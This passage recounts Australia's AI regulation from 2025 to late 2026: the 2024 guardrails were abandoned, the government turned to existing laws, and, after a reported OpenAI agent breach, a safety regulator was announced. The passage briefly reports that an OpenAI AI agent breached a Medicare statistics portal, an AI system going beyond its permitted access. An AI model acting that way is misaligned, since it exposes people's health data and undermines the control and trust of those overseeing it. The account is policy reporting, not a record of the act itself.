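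The ten guardrails never became law. In August 2025, Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025) reported that the government was working on lighter rules, shortly after the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, had called for AI laws to be a last resort. That December's National AI Plan relied on existing laws. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, objected that such laws mostly apply after the harm is done, according to IT Brief Australia's *Australia's AI plan criticised for business focus over safety & rights* (2025). In July 2026 the government announced an Office of AI to coordinate policy, according to The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal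 in June. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new laws could start in 2027. In October a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator, the kind of body the Council had opposed in 2023. It would enforce mandatory standards for frontier AI companies, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), whereas the 2024 guardrails would have covered anyone developing or deploying AI in high-risk settings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government would also consider a new offence for companies that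 fail to prevent harm by their models. The committee made more than 40 recommendations in its final report later that month, but at the start of December 2026 neither the recommendations nor the planned regulator had been legislated.
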